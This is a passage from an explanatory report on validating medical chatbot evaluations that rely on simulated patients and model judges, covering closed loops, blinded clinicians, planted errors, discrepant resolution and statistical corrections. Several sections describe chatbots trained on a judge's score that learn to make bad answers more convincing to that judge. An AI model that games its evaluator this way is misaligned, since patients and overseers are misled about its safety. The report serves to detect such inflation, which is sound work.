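Researchers can set the severity of each from 0 to 4. A patient might say "maybe last week?" instead of "three days ago".

A model told to act confused may invent symptoms, which would make the test unfair. *VeriSim* therefore splits each reply into separate medical claims and checks them against the patient's record, using a large database of medical terms. If a claim has no basis in the record, the simulator writes a new reply. These checks cut the rate of invented content from 24.2% to 6.7%.

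The team tested seven open models on 300 cases, giving each patient two kinds of difficulty at severity 1 to 3. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points, and conversations became 34% to 55% longer. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 69.2% for the best model, Qwen-2.5-72B, and from 58.0% to 33.5% for the weakest, Mistral-7B.

The experiment shows that these models rely heavily on patients explaining themselves clearly. It can't show how accurate the models would be with real patients, because the researchers chose how severe the simulated patients' difficulties should be. More severe difficulties would presumably have reduced accuracy further. A human doctor would also miss some diagnoses if a patient withheld an important symptom, so the drop in accuracy isn't entirely due to flaws in the models. One physician and one nurse rated the simulated patients about 4 out of 5 for realism,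 but these ratings have the same weakness as the VERA-MH ratings.

### What only a simulation can reach

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to use simulated patients. They can't ethically try an untested chatbot on suicidal people. Belli and colleagues also rejected human actors, who would be expensive, couldn't repeat the test for every new model, and would raise separate ethical questions.

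Real conversations of this kind are also rare. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. At that rate, they would have to read about 18,000 conversations to find 180 with such content. One recommended run of VERA-MH produces 180 conversations with at-risk personas before the public has used the chatbot being tested.

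Finding a failure in simulation can be useful even if the simulated users aren't representative. In the VERA-MH validation study, the judge found that in half of the 90 conversations, the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Developers can fix this without knowing exactly how common such users are. *SimAI* (2026), which bases each simulated patient on a network of linked thoughts, emotions and behaviours, found safety failures in long conversations with vulnerable users. Such conversations would be hard to study safely any other way.

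The argument works only if a real person could plausibly have written the messages that led to the failure. A chatbot that gives a poor answer after a simulated user repeats the same sentence six times may not have a problem worth fixing. The failure rate is also less informative than the failure itself, since the shopping study found that simulated users could make an agent look either better or worse than it was.

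A pass is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the kinds of user that somebody thought to simulate. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours showed how close the person was to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's safety classifier, one of its two layers of protection, didn't flag the messages. A clinician writing personas would probably not think of such a code.

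### Checking a simulator against real transcripts

To validate a simulator for a test like VERA-MH, researchers would need transcripts of real people talking to chatbots, with their consent and without identifying details. Transcripts of therapy sessions are a poor substitute because people talk to therapists differently. So are transcripts of actors, who may rely on the same assumptions about how patients behave that are built into the simulator.

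A comparison of simulated and real patients should cover several features of their conversations. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), models playing patients with respiratory problems closely matched human actors on clinical content but differed in style and emotional expression, which one overall realism score could have hidden. For suicide risk, the most important features are probably how many people mention suicidal thoughts at all, how late in the conversation they do so, and how often they only hint at them.

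Researchers should compare how much simulated and real patients vary, as well as their averages. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated patients with depression. The simulated patients wrote too much, resembled one another too closely and recovered too fast. By about the third turn, most had moved from describing their problems to reflecting on them or changing their outlook. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still describing their problems.

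Twenty mental health professionals largely agreed with the benchmark about which simulated patients were better (kappa 0.82). But its human conversations came from crowd workers and actors playing patients, so, like other comparisons of this kind, it doesn't compare simulated patients with real ones. The simulated patients were also talking to a model counsellor, whose replies may have rushed them.

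A patient simulator is meant to predict how a chatbot will perform, so it must do more than sound like a patient. The most direct check would be to grade real and simulated conversations with a chatbot people already use, applying the same rubric to both, and compare the failure rates. Both sets must involve the same chatbot, because what a person writes next depends on the last reply. VERA-MH's judge can already grade existing conversations. Researchers would then repeat the comparison with chatbots they hadn't used to develop the simulator, and report the results separately by age, dialect and language.

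Researchers would need about 200 at-risk conversations of each kind for this, if they want to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 20%. Finding the real ones would mean searching some 20,000 conversations. A model could do most of the searching, but it might overlook people who use coded language or only hint, who are also the people a simulator is most likely to get wrong. So clinicians would also have to read a random sample, as they did for Ash. The model judge there had flagged all six conversations that clinicians identified, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

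## How a validation study can detect a closed loop

A reader can start checking for a closed loop by listing who or what produced each part of an evaluation. Suppose a company publishes a study of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It reports that version 2 scored 84 out of 100, up from 71 for version 1, and that the model judge agreed with doctors on 91% of answers. The table shows the origin of each part of the study.

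| Stage | Who or what produced it | External anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model A wrote 2,000, using 50 real questions from a pharmacy as examples | Partial |
| Selection | Model B discarded 400 questions it rated unrealistic | None |
| Patients' replies | Model A | None |
| Rubrics | Model B wrote 1,600, and a pharmacist corrected 200 | For 200 questions |
| Chatbot | The company trained model A, using model C's scores as the reward | None |
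| Grading | Model C | None |
| Judge validation | Two doctors marked 150 of version 1's answers after seeing model C's marks | Weak |
| Patient follow-up | Nobody | None |

The doctors never saw an answer from version 2, which model C both trained and graded. Apart from the pharmacist's corrections, nothing outside the models supports the rise from 71 to 84, though the company could truthfully say that clinicians had validated its judge.

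Readers can easily overlook the selection stage. In their review of 49 studies, Li and colleagues use the term "hidden judge" for any component, such as a safety filter, that scores, filters or ranks clinical content but is not treated as a judge. None of the studies audited these components. The German paper *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* suggests that hospitals store each automated score with the model's name, the prompt, the random seed and the time, which would make such a table easier to fill in later.

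Published studies often provide some of the information needed to fill in the table. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, for example, has an anchor at two stages, the patients' questions and the physicians' classifications. A reader would also want to know whether the physicians saw the judge's classifications and whether anyone had used the judge to improve the system.

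### Blinded clinicians and fresh answers

The company should ask clinicians to mark new answers from version 2 without telling them which version wrote each answer or how model C marked it. The questions should be new too, because models may have seen published ones in training. By Dietz's argument, the 91% agreement on version 1 is weak evidence of agreement on version 2.

A validation study should compare clinicians' marks with the judge's marks on each answer, as well as on average. Dietz and colleagues cite research on conversational systems in which two rankings of the systems matched perfectly even though agreement on individual items was as low as 0.12.

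A loop is likely if the judge misses many answers that clinicians consider unsafe, especially if it missed fewer in version 1. The company would need a fairly large sample to detect this. If 5% of answers are unsafe, 300 answers contain about 15 unsafe ones. A judge that catches nine of them has a sensitivity of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 80%. Even a large sample can't reveal errors that the clinicians share with the models.

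### The gap before and after development

The company can test whether development against the judge inflated the score by having clinicians and the judge mark answers from both versions, mixed together in random order. Suppose the clinicians' average rises from 70 to 74 while the judge's rises from 71 to 84. The gap has grown from 1 point to 10, so nine of the 13 points gained in the judge's marks do not appear in the clinicians' marks. If the gap varies between answers with a standard deviation of 20 points, marking 200 answers from each version gives the nine-point change a standard error of 2 points.

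If a judge were always 10 points too generous, the gap would stay the same, so measuring the change in the gap is a better test of training effects than a single comparison. In the earlier search-engine simulation, the share of system pairs that the judge and human assessors ranked differently rose from 8% to 18%.

A growing gap doesn't prove that the chatbot learned to exploit the judge. Version 2 might write longer answers, which are harder to grade. The company could check by building another version without the judge, perhaps from doctors' own answers, and seeing whether the gap grows there too.

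A stable gap between the true and reported error rates can also be misleading. In the earlier example of shared errors, the gap narrowed from 2.8 points to 2.1 while the judge's sensitivity fell sharply. The company should therefore report the judge's sensitivity for each version along with the average scores.

### Crossing every judge with every system

A judge that gives its own model family high marks may give every system high marks. To separate general leniency from favouritism, researchers can have several judges mark several systems, using the same instructions throughout because leniency can depend on them. Li and colleagues' review of 134 studies describes a grader that was lenient until its users told it to mark more strictly.

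In this invented example, each number shows how many points more a judge gave than blinded clinicians did.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | +14 | +6 | +11 |
| Judge B | +2 | +2 | +7 |
| Judge C | 0 | 0 | +5 |

Judge A scores systems B and C 4 points higher than judge B does, which is general leniency. It scores system A 12 points higher, so the extra 8 points are favouritism towards its own family. Dietz points to a statistical method by Spiliopoulou and colleagues for estimating this kind of bias in real data, where the pattern is less tidy.

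All three judges also overrate system C by 5 points more than they overrate system B. Its style might raise all three scores, or the judges might miss the same errors. The crossed design can show that a judge favours a system, but not whether the cause is style or missing knowledge.

### Planted errors

Researchers can test a judge by planting errors in correct outputs instead of waiting for real mistakes. The judge should also grade the correct originals, because a judge that flags everything will catch every planted error.

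*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested LLM judges on sequences of actions by AI agents that look up patients' data and order drugs or tests in a simulated hospital record system. The study took 193 correct sequences and made 416 copies with one error each. It also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal, to check that the judges weren't simply reacting to any change. Six judges marked every sequence separately.

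When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct sequences and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. If a study had counted only the errors they caught, they would have appeared to detect about half of them. When the judges could also see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data it retrieved, they flagged only 6% of the correct sequences, and they flagged faulty ones 75 percentage points more often.

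A difference near zero for errors that clinicians readily recognise suggests a loop. However, researchers need to read the judge's explanations before concluding that it lacks medical knowledge. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts in which judges had labelled a sequence safe although the agent had misreported a clinical value. In nine of them, the judge had identified the contradiction and still labelled the sequence safe.

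Whoever plants the errors should not see the rubric, a precaution Farrow and colleagues took. A model can only plant mistakes that it can identify as mistakes, so a test built by a model leaves out errors that all the models share. Clinicians should therefore supply some errors, ideally from real incidents.

Planted errors are also far more common in a test than real errors are in practice. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of sequences contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

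### Answers for the wrong patient

None of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed tested whether the judge took the individual patient into account, even though advice that suits one patient can harm another. A researcher can run this test by swapping answers between similar patients.

Suppose a healthy man asks about a sore knee, and the chatbot tells him to take ibuprofen for a few days. The researcher then attaches that answer to a question from a woman who also has a sore knee but takes lisinopril. The answer is still fluent and relevant, but it is no longer safe, so the judge should score it much lower than before. Blinded clinicians should score the same swapped answers for comparison. If only the clinicians' scores fall, the judge is rewarding medical-sounding text without checking that it suits the patient.

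The two patients in a swap should differ in one fact that changes the right advice, and the researcher should remove names, ages and other giveaways. Otherwise the swap is too easy to catch, as when an answer about a sore knee is attached to a question about a rash, or an answer calls the woman "he". In Ghafouri's study, judges with the full sequence caught 98% of actions on the wrong patient's record, but they could do so by comparing record numbers, which is much easier than noticing that the advice is wrong for someone on lisinopril.

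Passing this test shows that the judge uses the patient's details, but not that it interprets them correctly in unswapped cases.

### Facts the judge cannot infer

The strongest test compares the judge's scores with something that happened afterward. The company could collect conversations from patients who later had a kidney function test, hide the result from both the chatbot and the judge, and check whether the judge scored advice higher when the result supported it. If advice that the result contradicted scores just as high, the scores measure something other than whether the advice was right.

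*Artificial intelligence versus classical scoring systems* tested a ChatGPT-based tool that predicted whether an operation would clear a patient's kidney stones. The study did not test a judge, but it did compare the tool's predictions with what happened after surgery.

A later fact is useful only if a model can't guess it from the conversation. Dietz and colleagues recommend checking this by asking a model to try. Individual results can also mislead, because good advice is sometimes followed by a bad result. If only patients who looked ill had a blood test, the comparison leaves out those whose problems nobody suspected. The Nigerian study avoided this problem because its laboratory tests didn't depend on a physician's order.

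### Why adding another judge is not enough

A researcher learns much more when two judges disagree than when they agree, because disagreement means at least one of them is wrong, and a clinician can find out which. In the invented table of judges and systems, judge A's bias towards system A would be visible even without the clinicians' marks, because its scores for system A would stand out from the other judges' scores. But all three judges give system C an extra 5 points, and without the clinicians' marks a researcher could not distinguish this shared error from better performance.

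Extra judges added little in Ghafouri's results. Combining all six raised the difference between faulty and correct sequences from 81 percentage points for the best judge to about 85, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. Adding a different kind of check, a program that applied fixed rules to the full record, helped more. It raised the share of planted errors caught from 87% with a majority of the judges alone to 97%.

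### When only disagreements are rechecked

Diagnostic researchers faced the same problem when they evaluated a new test without a perfect test to compare it with. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers tests with a yes-or-no result. It is not binding and predates model judges, but its reasoning applies to them directly.

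The FDA warns against discrepant resolution, in which researchers compare a new test with an imperfect one, recheck only the cases where the two disagree, and assume that the rest are correct. The next table applies the FDA's figures to 220 chatbot answers, with a model judge as the new test, one doctor as the imperfect comparison, and a specialist panel as the reference standard.

| Judge | Doctor | Answers | Panel: unsafe | Panel: safe |
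|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe | Safe | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The judge and the doctor mark nine answers differently. The panel agrees with the judge's marks on eight of them, so the researchers correct the doctor's marks and recalculate.

| | Judge against the doctor | After rechecking nine disagreements | Judge against the panel on all 220 |
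|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matched | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Unsafe answers caught | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |

The judge missed about one in seven unsafe answers, but rechecking made it look nearly perfect. Of the seven unsafe answers it missed, six are in the bottom row of the first table, where the doctor made the same mistake and nobody rechecked the answer. Critics of model judges worry about these shared errors.

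This procedure can only raise agreement, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise agreement. In this example, flipping a coin to settle each of the nine disagreements would raise it to about 98% on average.

The remedy is to have the panel also recheck some of the agreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits Meier with suggesting in 1998 that a random sample of them be rechecked, and proposes a way to calculate sensitivity and specificity from the results. The sample has to be large enough to be likely to include an error. Of the 211 agreements here, seven are wrong. A random sample of 50 would miss all seven about 15% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 1%.

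Asking a third doctor to settle disagreements between two others is less of a problem, as long as the judge model's verdict doesn't affect which answers are rechecked. Philipp and colleagues did this for most of their German questions.

### When the judge helps set its own standard

Incorporation bias arises when a test forms part of the reference standard used to evaluate it. The FDA warns that such a comparison tends to overstate agreement. A study of a model judge has this bias if the judge's verdict counts as a vote on the expert panel, or if doctors create the reference marks by editing the judge's marks.

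Ghafouri's study has a mild form of this problem. A sequence counted as correct only if it passed the rule-checking program's rules, so the program could not raise false alarms on the correct sequences. The program's contribution to the 97% detection rate is real, but the study can't show how many false alarms the program would raise elsewhere.

Showing experts the judge's score has a similar effect. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of answers and a doctor on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 78% of answers. Suppose the doctor then sees the judge's verdict first and adopts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. Agreement rises to 89%, above the judge's true accuracy, even though the judge hasn't changed. The doctor's accuracy falls to 87.5%.

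Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer first were more likely to adopt it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. They suggest measuring this effect by comparing the marks assessors give with and without seeing the model's answer. Researchers can also insert deliberately wrong verdicts and count how many the experts correct.

The FDA also warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it is. *MeditronFO* therefore risked overstating its judges' performance by validating them only where all the clinicians agreed. The FDA advises against discarding unclear results, too. One option it suggests is to calculate the figures twice, counting unclear results first as positive and then as negative. Philipp and colleagues could do this with the answers that physicians declined to mark.

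Percent agreement can rise just because unsafe answers become rarer. In an FDA example, reducing the share of patients with the condition from 23% to 7% raised overall agreement from 95.9% to 97.5%, while agreement on positive cases fell from 90.9% to 76.8%.

### What reporting guidelines cover

Medical journals often expect authors to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of what a paper should describe. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains that older guidelines for medical AI don't fully suit language models, because a model can give different answers to the same question and may have seen the test data during training.

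TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, is a guideline for reporting studies of language models. The kidney-stone study lists what it reported under the guideline: data sources, how the model produced its outputs, prompts, performance measures, human oversight and statistical methods. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to research on kidney medicine and found that many studies gave incomplete information about their data and prompts.

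These items would help a reader fill in much of the provenance table, but a study could report all of them and still be a closed loop. The kidney-stone study's list omits whether experts saw automated scores before giving their own and whether developers trained a system on its judge's marks. *The performance of large language models in dentomaxillofacial radiology* comes closer with a quality checklist, adapted from TRIPOD-LLM, that includes the reference standard as one of three main areas. For a study with a model judge, that area should cover who set the standard, what they saw, and which version of the system they assessed.

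### What MedJUDGE asks for at each level of risk

Li and colleagues, who carried out the 49-study review, propose MedJUDGE, a framework for model judges in healthcare that sets stricter requirements as the possible harm to patients increases.

| | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of use | Research and education | Checking notes that a person will verify | Triage or medication alerts |
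| Judge's model family | Preferably different from the system's | Test with a different family | Test with a panel of several families |
| Expert validation | Panel at one site | Specialists at several sites | Several institutions, with replication |
| Monitoring | Fixed version and logged dates | Recalibration every quarter | Continuous, with known test cases |
| Highest acceptable error rate for the whole pipeline | 30% | 10% | 5% |

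MedJUDGE recommends adding experts until each new one changes the agreement figure by less than about 0.05. At every level of risk, the judge must also pass three bias tests. Changing the order of the answers or the scoring scale should alter scores by less than 5%, and the correlation between score and answer length should be below 0.2.

The limits on pipeline errors are meant to catch mistakes that build up when several judges work in sequence. If each of three judges is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, which exceeds even the low-risk limit. A majority vote of the same three judges would be wrong about 6% of the time, or 11% if their errors had a correlation of 0.6.

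Li and colleagues say all these thresholds still need testing on real clinical tasks. The 30% limit has a particularly weak basis. They derive it by subtracting the highest macro F1 between physicians in HealthBench, 0.73, from 1 and treating the resulting 0.27 as the rate of disagreement. Macro F1 isn't the percentage of cases on which physicians agree, so the subtraction doesn't give that rate.

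MedJUDGE would catch some closed loops, mainly because it requires outside experts and tests with known errors of different severity. But its three compulsory bias tests need no outside evidence, so a judge could pass them all while sharing every error with the system under test. Its test for self-preference presents the same text under different models' names, so it would miss a judge that favours familiar phrasing regardless of the name attached. The crossed design would detect that preference. MedJUDGE's five safety tests leave out the wrong-patient problem, although Li and colleagues call the neglect of patient context a fundamental gap.

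Under these risk levels, an important use could get only the lightest checks. A published benchmark would probably count as low risk because it doesn't directly affect anyone's care, but hospitals may rely on its scores when they choose a system that directly affects care.

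## What anchoring to experts or outcomes requires

Evaluators usually use clinicians' grades as the external anchor because they cost far less to collect than data on patient outcomes. But two clinicians often grade the same answer differently, and an evaluator needs to know why before treating either grade as the truth.

### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the answer-criterion pairs they marked in the data OpenAI collected to validate HealthBench's grader. In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in the marks came from each possible source.

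| Source | Share of the variation in marks |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

They attribute the large remainder to the individual case. However, their model had no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences in whether answers meet a criterion. Based on the disagreement rate, roughly 23 of the 82 points are differences between answers, and roughly 59 are disagreement that neither the criterion nor a physician's general strictness explains.

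Few physicians were consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the marks of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so screening out harsh markers would achieve little. Using more markers per case would help more. On these figures, the answers and criteria account for only about 39% of the variation in single marks, but about 66% of the variation in the average of three physicians' marks.

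Whether to pay for extra markers depends on the purpose. Suppose a developer can afford 300 marks. For estimating an average score, marking 300 cases once gives a smaller standard error (about 2.5 points) than marking 100 cases three times (about 3.3). But single marks are too unreliable for identifying which answers are unsafe or measuring how many of them the judge catches.

Physicians may also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure this because nobody in the HealthBench data marked the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies containing abnormal cells matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Showing each clinician a few cases twice would add little to the cost of any validation study.

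### What makes a clinician's mark usable

The clinician has to grade the answer before seeing the judge's verdict, for the reasons the FDA gives. The clinician also needs enough information about the patient. OpenAI's physicians had separately labelled some conversations by type of uncertainty, and Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement rates across those types.

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
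|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| The medical evidence itself is unsettled | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Two doctors may disagree about ibuprofen for the woman on lisinopril only because one assumes her kidneys are healthy and the other doesn't. A blood test result would settle that. The comparison suggests that evaluators could reduce disagreement by giving clinicians the full record or letting them examine the patient. The benefit may be modest, because these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The study also didn't test whether giving physicians the missing facts reduces disagreement.

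A relevant specialty ought to matter too, but the HealthBench data can't show whether it does. Physicians who marked cases in their apparent specialty were no more likely to agree with their colleagues, though Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases OpenAI had assigned, which was a weak guide. Until better evidence exists, evaluators can match clinicians to cases and let them decline any they don't feel able to judge, as the German flashcard study did.

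Evaluators should also publish every clinician's mark, not just the majority verdict. A judge that passes an answer two of three physicians failed agrees with the third, but a judge that passes an answer all three failed has probably made a mistake. Majority verdicts alone don't distinguish these cases. Individual marks let readers check the judge where its errors are hardest to excuse, on answers the physicians marked unanimously.

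### Correcting many scores with a few expert marks

If clinicians mark a random sample of the answers, an evaluator can use those marks to correct the judge's scores on the rest.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 chatbot answers, and experts mark a random 400 of them.

| | Expert: pass | Expert: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 316 | 44 |
| Judge: fail | 12 | 28 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 86% of the 400 answers. But it passes 360 of them, while the experts pass 328, so its pass rate is 8 percentage points too high.

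The Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, works backwards from the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. Let θ be the true pass rate, g the share of good answers that the judge passes, and b the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate p is made up of good answers it rightly passes and bad answers it wrongly passes:

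p = gθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ).

Solving for the true pass rate gives

θ = (p + b − 1) / (g + b − 1).

Here g is 316/328, or 96.3%, and b is 28/72, or 38.9%. The corrected pass rate is (0.900 + 0.389 − 1) / (0.963 + 0.389 − 1), which is 0.289 / 0.352, or 82%.

The denominator, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is also the factor by which a judge shrinks real differences. With an index of 0.352, a true improvement of 10 points raises the judge's pass rate by only about 3.5 points, even if its error rates stay the same.

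Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's error rates. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overstated the pass rate in the expert-marked sample:

θ = 0.90 − (44 − 12)/400 = 0.82.

Both methods give 82%, but they differ in precision. The standard error (SE) of the prediction-powered estimate comes from

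SE² = p(1 − p)/N + V/n,

where N is the 10,000 judge scores, n is the 400 expert marks, and V is the variance of the difference between the judge's mark and the expert's. The two differ on 14% of answers, and the average difference is 0.08, so V is 0.14 − 0.08², or 0.1336. The standard error is √(0.09/10,000 + 0.1336/400), or 1.85 points, and nearly all of it comes from the 400 expert marks.

If the evaluator had used only the experts' marks, the estimate would still have been 82%, with a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18/400), or 1.92 points, so the 10,000 judge scores barely improved the estimate's precision.

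A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is a poor guide to the experts' marks. It starts from the experts' pass rate and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the large set and the small one. With λ at 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ at 1 the result is essentially the plain method. The most precise choice is

λ = C / ((1 + n/N) × p(1 − p)),

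where C is the covariance, a measure of how far the two sets of marks rise and fall together. Here C is 0.79 − 0.90 × 0.82, or 0.052, because both pass 79% of the answers. That makes λ about 0.56 and reduces the standard error to 1.72 points. Experts working alone would have needed about 497 marks to match it, so the 10,000 judge scores are worth about 97 extra expert marks.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of about 3.9 points, twice that of the experts' marks alone, because dividing by 0.352 nearly triples any error in the estimated rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. No judge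 gave a more precise corrected result than the human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini met their condition for beating human marks.

Correcting against the experts' grades does not remove any errors the experts make, so the 82% is the share of answers that these experts would pass, including any they pass by mistake. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust for human errors if their rates are known, but the adjustment assumes that the judge and the human make mistakes independently, which is false if both learned the same outdated advice.

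### How many expert marks a judge can save

More judge scores would hardly change the result. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the possible saving depends on the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. If r is that correlation, then even with unlimited judge scores, no unbiased method can do better than multiplying the number of expert marks by

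1 / (1 − r²).

In the worked case r² is about 0.20, so the limit is 1.26 times the original 400 marks, a gain equivalent to about 102 extra marks. The first 1,000 judge scores provide about 68 of those.

The saving looks even smaller in dollars. At the rates for clinicians and the most expensive judge in the Rwandan study, 97 expert marks would cost about $890, while 10,000 judge scores would cost $1,200. A cheaper judge would lower the second figure, as would collecting only 1,000 scores, which would cost $120.

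Dorner and colleagues' main result is that when a judge is no better at judging than the system under test is at its task, the judge's scores can at most double the effective number of expert marks. The reason is easiest to see with a very good system. If the system fails on 5% of questions and the judge is wrong about 5% of answers, many of the answers the judge marks wrong will be right, and only an expert can tell which.

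The theorem applies when the judge's agreement with the experts is no higher than the system's pass rate. The worked case falls just outside it, with 86% agreement and an 82% pass rate. Meeting the theorem's condition doesn't guarantee a doubling, and a somewhat better judge may still save much less, as this one does.

Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge usually reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of two in experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. With pass-or-fail judge scores, the only exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models tested date from 2024, but the theorem doesn't depend on the model. The limit could matter more as medical systems improve, because their failures become rarer and the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the failures it flags.

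The limit is less strict when judging is much easier than answering. A judge given a specialist's diagnosis, as the South African jury was, may be far more accurate than the system it grades, but the diagnosis is expensive to obtain.

High agreement between a judge and experts doesn't guarantee any saving in expert grading. If experts pass 90% of a system's answers and a judge passes 90% at random, they agree 82% of the time and the judge's average is exactly right, yet its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good. Agreement is also a poor measure of bias. With 86% agreement, a judge's pass rate could be as much as 14 percentage points too high or too low.

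Evaluators should decide in advance how many expert marks to collect, because stopping as soon as the result looks decisive makes it unreliable. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated evaluators who recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each of 3,000 answers. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. With a method designed for repeated checking, this rose to 99.5%, but the intervals were wider.

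### Why the correction expires

A developer who has paid for 400 expert marks on version 1 of a chatbot will want to reuse the resulting correction for version 2. This can go wrong, as two hypothetical versions show.

In version 2A, more answers are good and the judge's error rates stay the same. In version 2B, the answers are no better than before, but the bad ones are more convincing, so the judge fails only 20% of the bad answers instead of 39%.

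| | Version 2A | Version 2B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Judge's pass rate | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen with version 1's error rates | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Subtracting version 1's 8 points | 84.8% | 85.4% |

Rogan–Gladen handles version 2A correctly, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. They argue that the share of good answers often changes between the marked sample and later tests, while the judge's error rates may not. But for version 2B, its estimate shows a gain of nearly 10 points when there was none. Training on the judge's score tends to produce systems like version 2B.

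Ameur and colleagues derived the size of this mistake. If the judge's rates are g and b for the old system and g′ and b′ for the new one, the corrected pass rate is wrong by

[θ(g′ − g) + (1 − θ)(b − b′)] / (g + b − 1).

For version 2B this is 0.18 × 0.189 / 0.352, or 9.7 points. The small denominator magnifies the change in the judge's accuracy.

A judge's error rates can change without any attempt to exploit it. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents doing tasks on websites, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of short successful attempts but only 18% to 48% of long ones. A medical system that asks more questions might therefore look worse just because its conversations are longer.

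Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real comparison in which an LLM judge's marks put two models in the wrong order. On biology questions with known answers, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge's uncorrected marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's Youden index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Prediction-powered inference, with separate marks for each model, got the order right but overstated Gemma's lead at about 15 points.

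Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's Youden index for each system and the difference between the two. This requires expert marks for every system, which removes much of the benefit of sharing a correction. Replacing the judge takes less expert work, because the developer can run the new judge on answers that experts have already marked, as long as the system under test hasn't changed.

Having experts mark a fresh random sample of each system's results removes most of the bias. In a simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that a correction shared across the agents was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never produced the correct ranking in 250 attempts. When experts marked a random sample of each agent's results, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. A medical developer should therefore budget for new expert marks for every version whose score it intends to publish.

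### Estimating accuracy with no reference standard

Latent-class statistical methods estimate a judge's accuracy without expert marks. They treat the truth about each answer as a hidden category and infer it from the pattern of agreement between several imperfect tests. Medical and veterinary researchers use them for diseases that no available test can identify with certainty.

The best-known version, by Hui and Walter, needs two tests and two populations. For model judges, these could be two judges and two sets of chatbot answers. Let u be the share of unsafe answers in one set, s₁ and s₂ the judges' sensitivities, and t₁ and t₂ their specificities. The share of answers that both judges flag is then

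s₁s₂u + (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)(1 − u).

Similar equations describe the answers that only one judge flags and those that neither flags. Two sets of answers give six independent equations in six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two unsafe shares. The equations can therefore be solved without knowing which answers are unsafe.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which applied the method to blood tests for a livestock disease, lists the assumptions behind it. Applied to judges, they are:

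- The share of unsafe answers differs between the two sets.
- Each judge is equally accurate on both sets.
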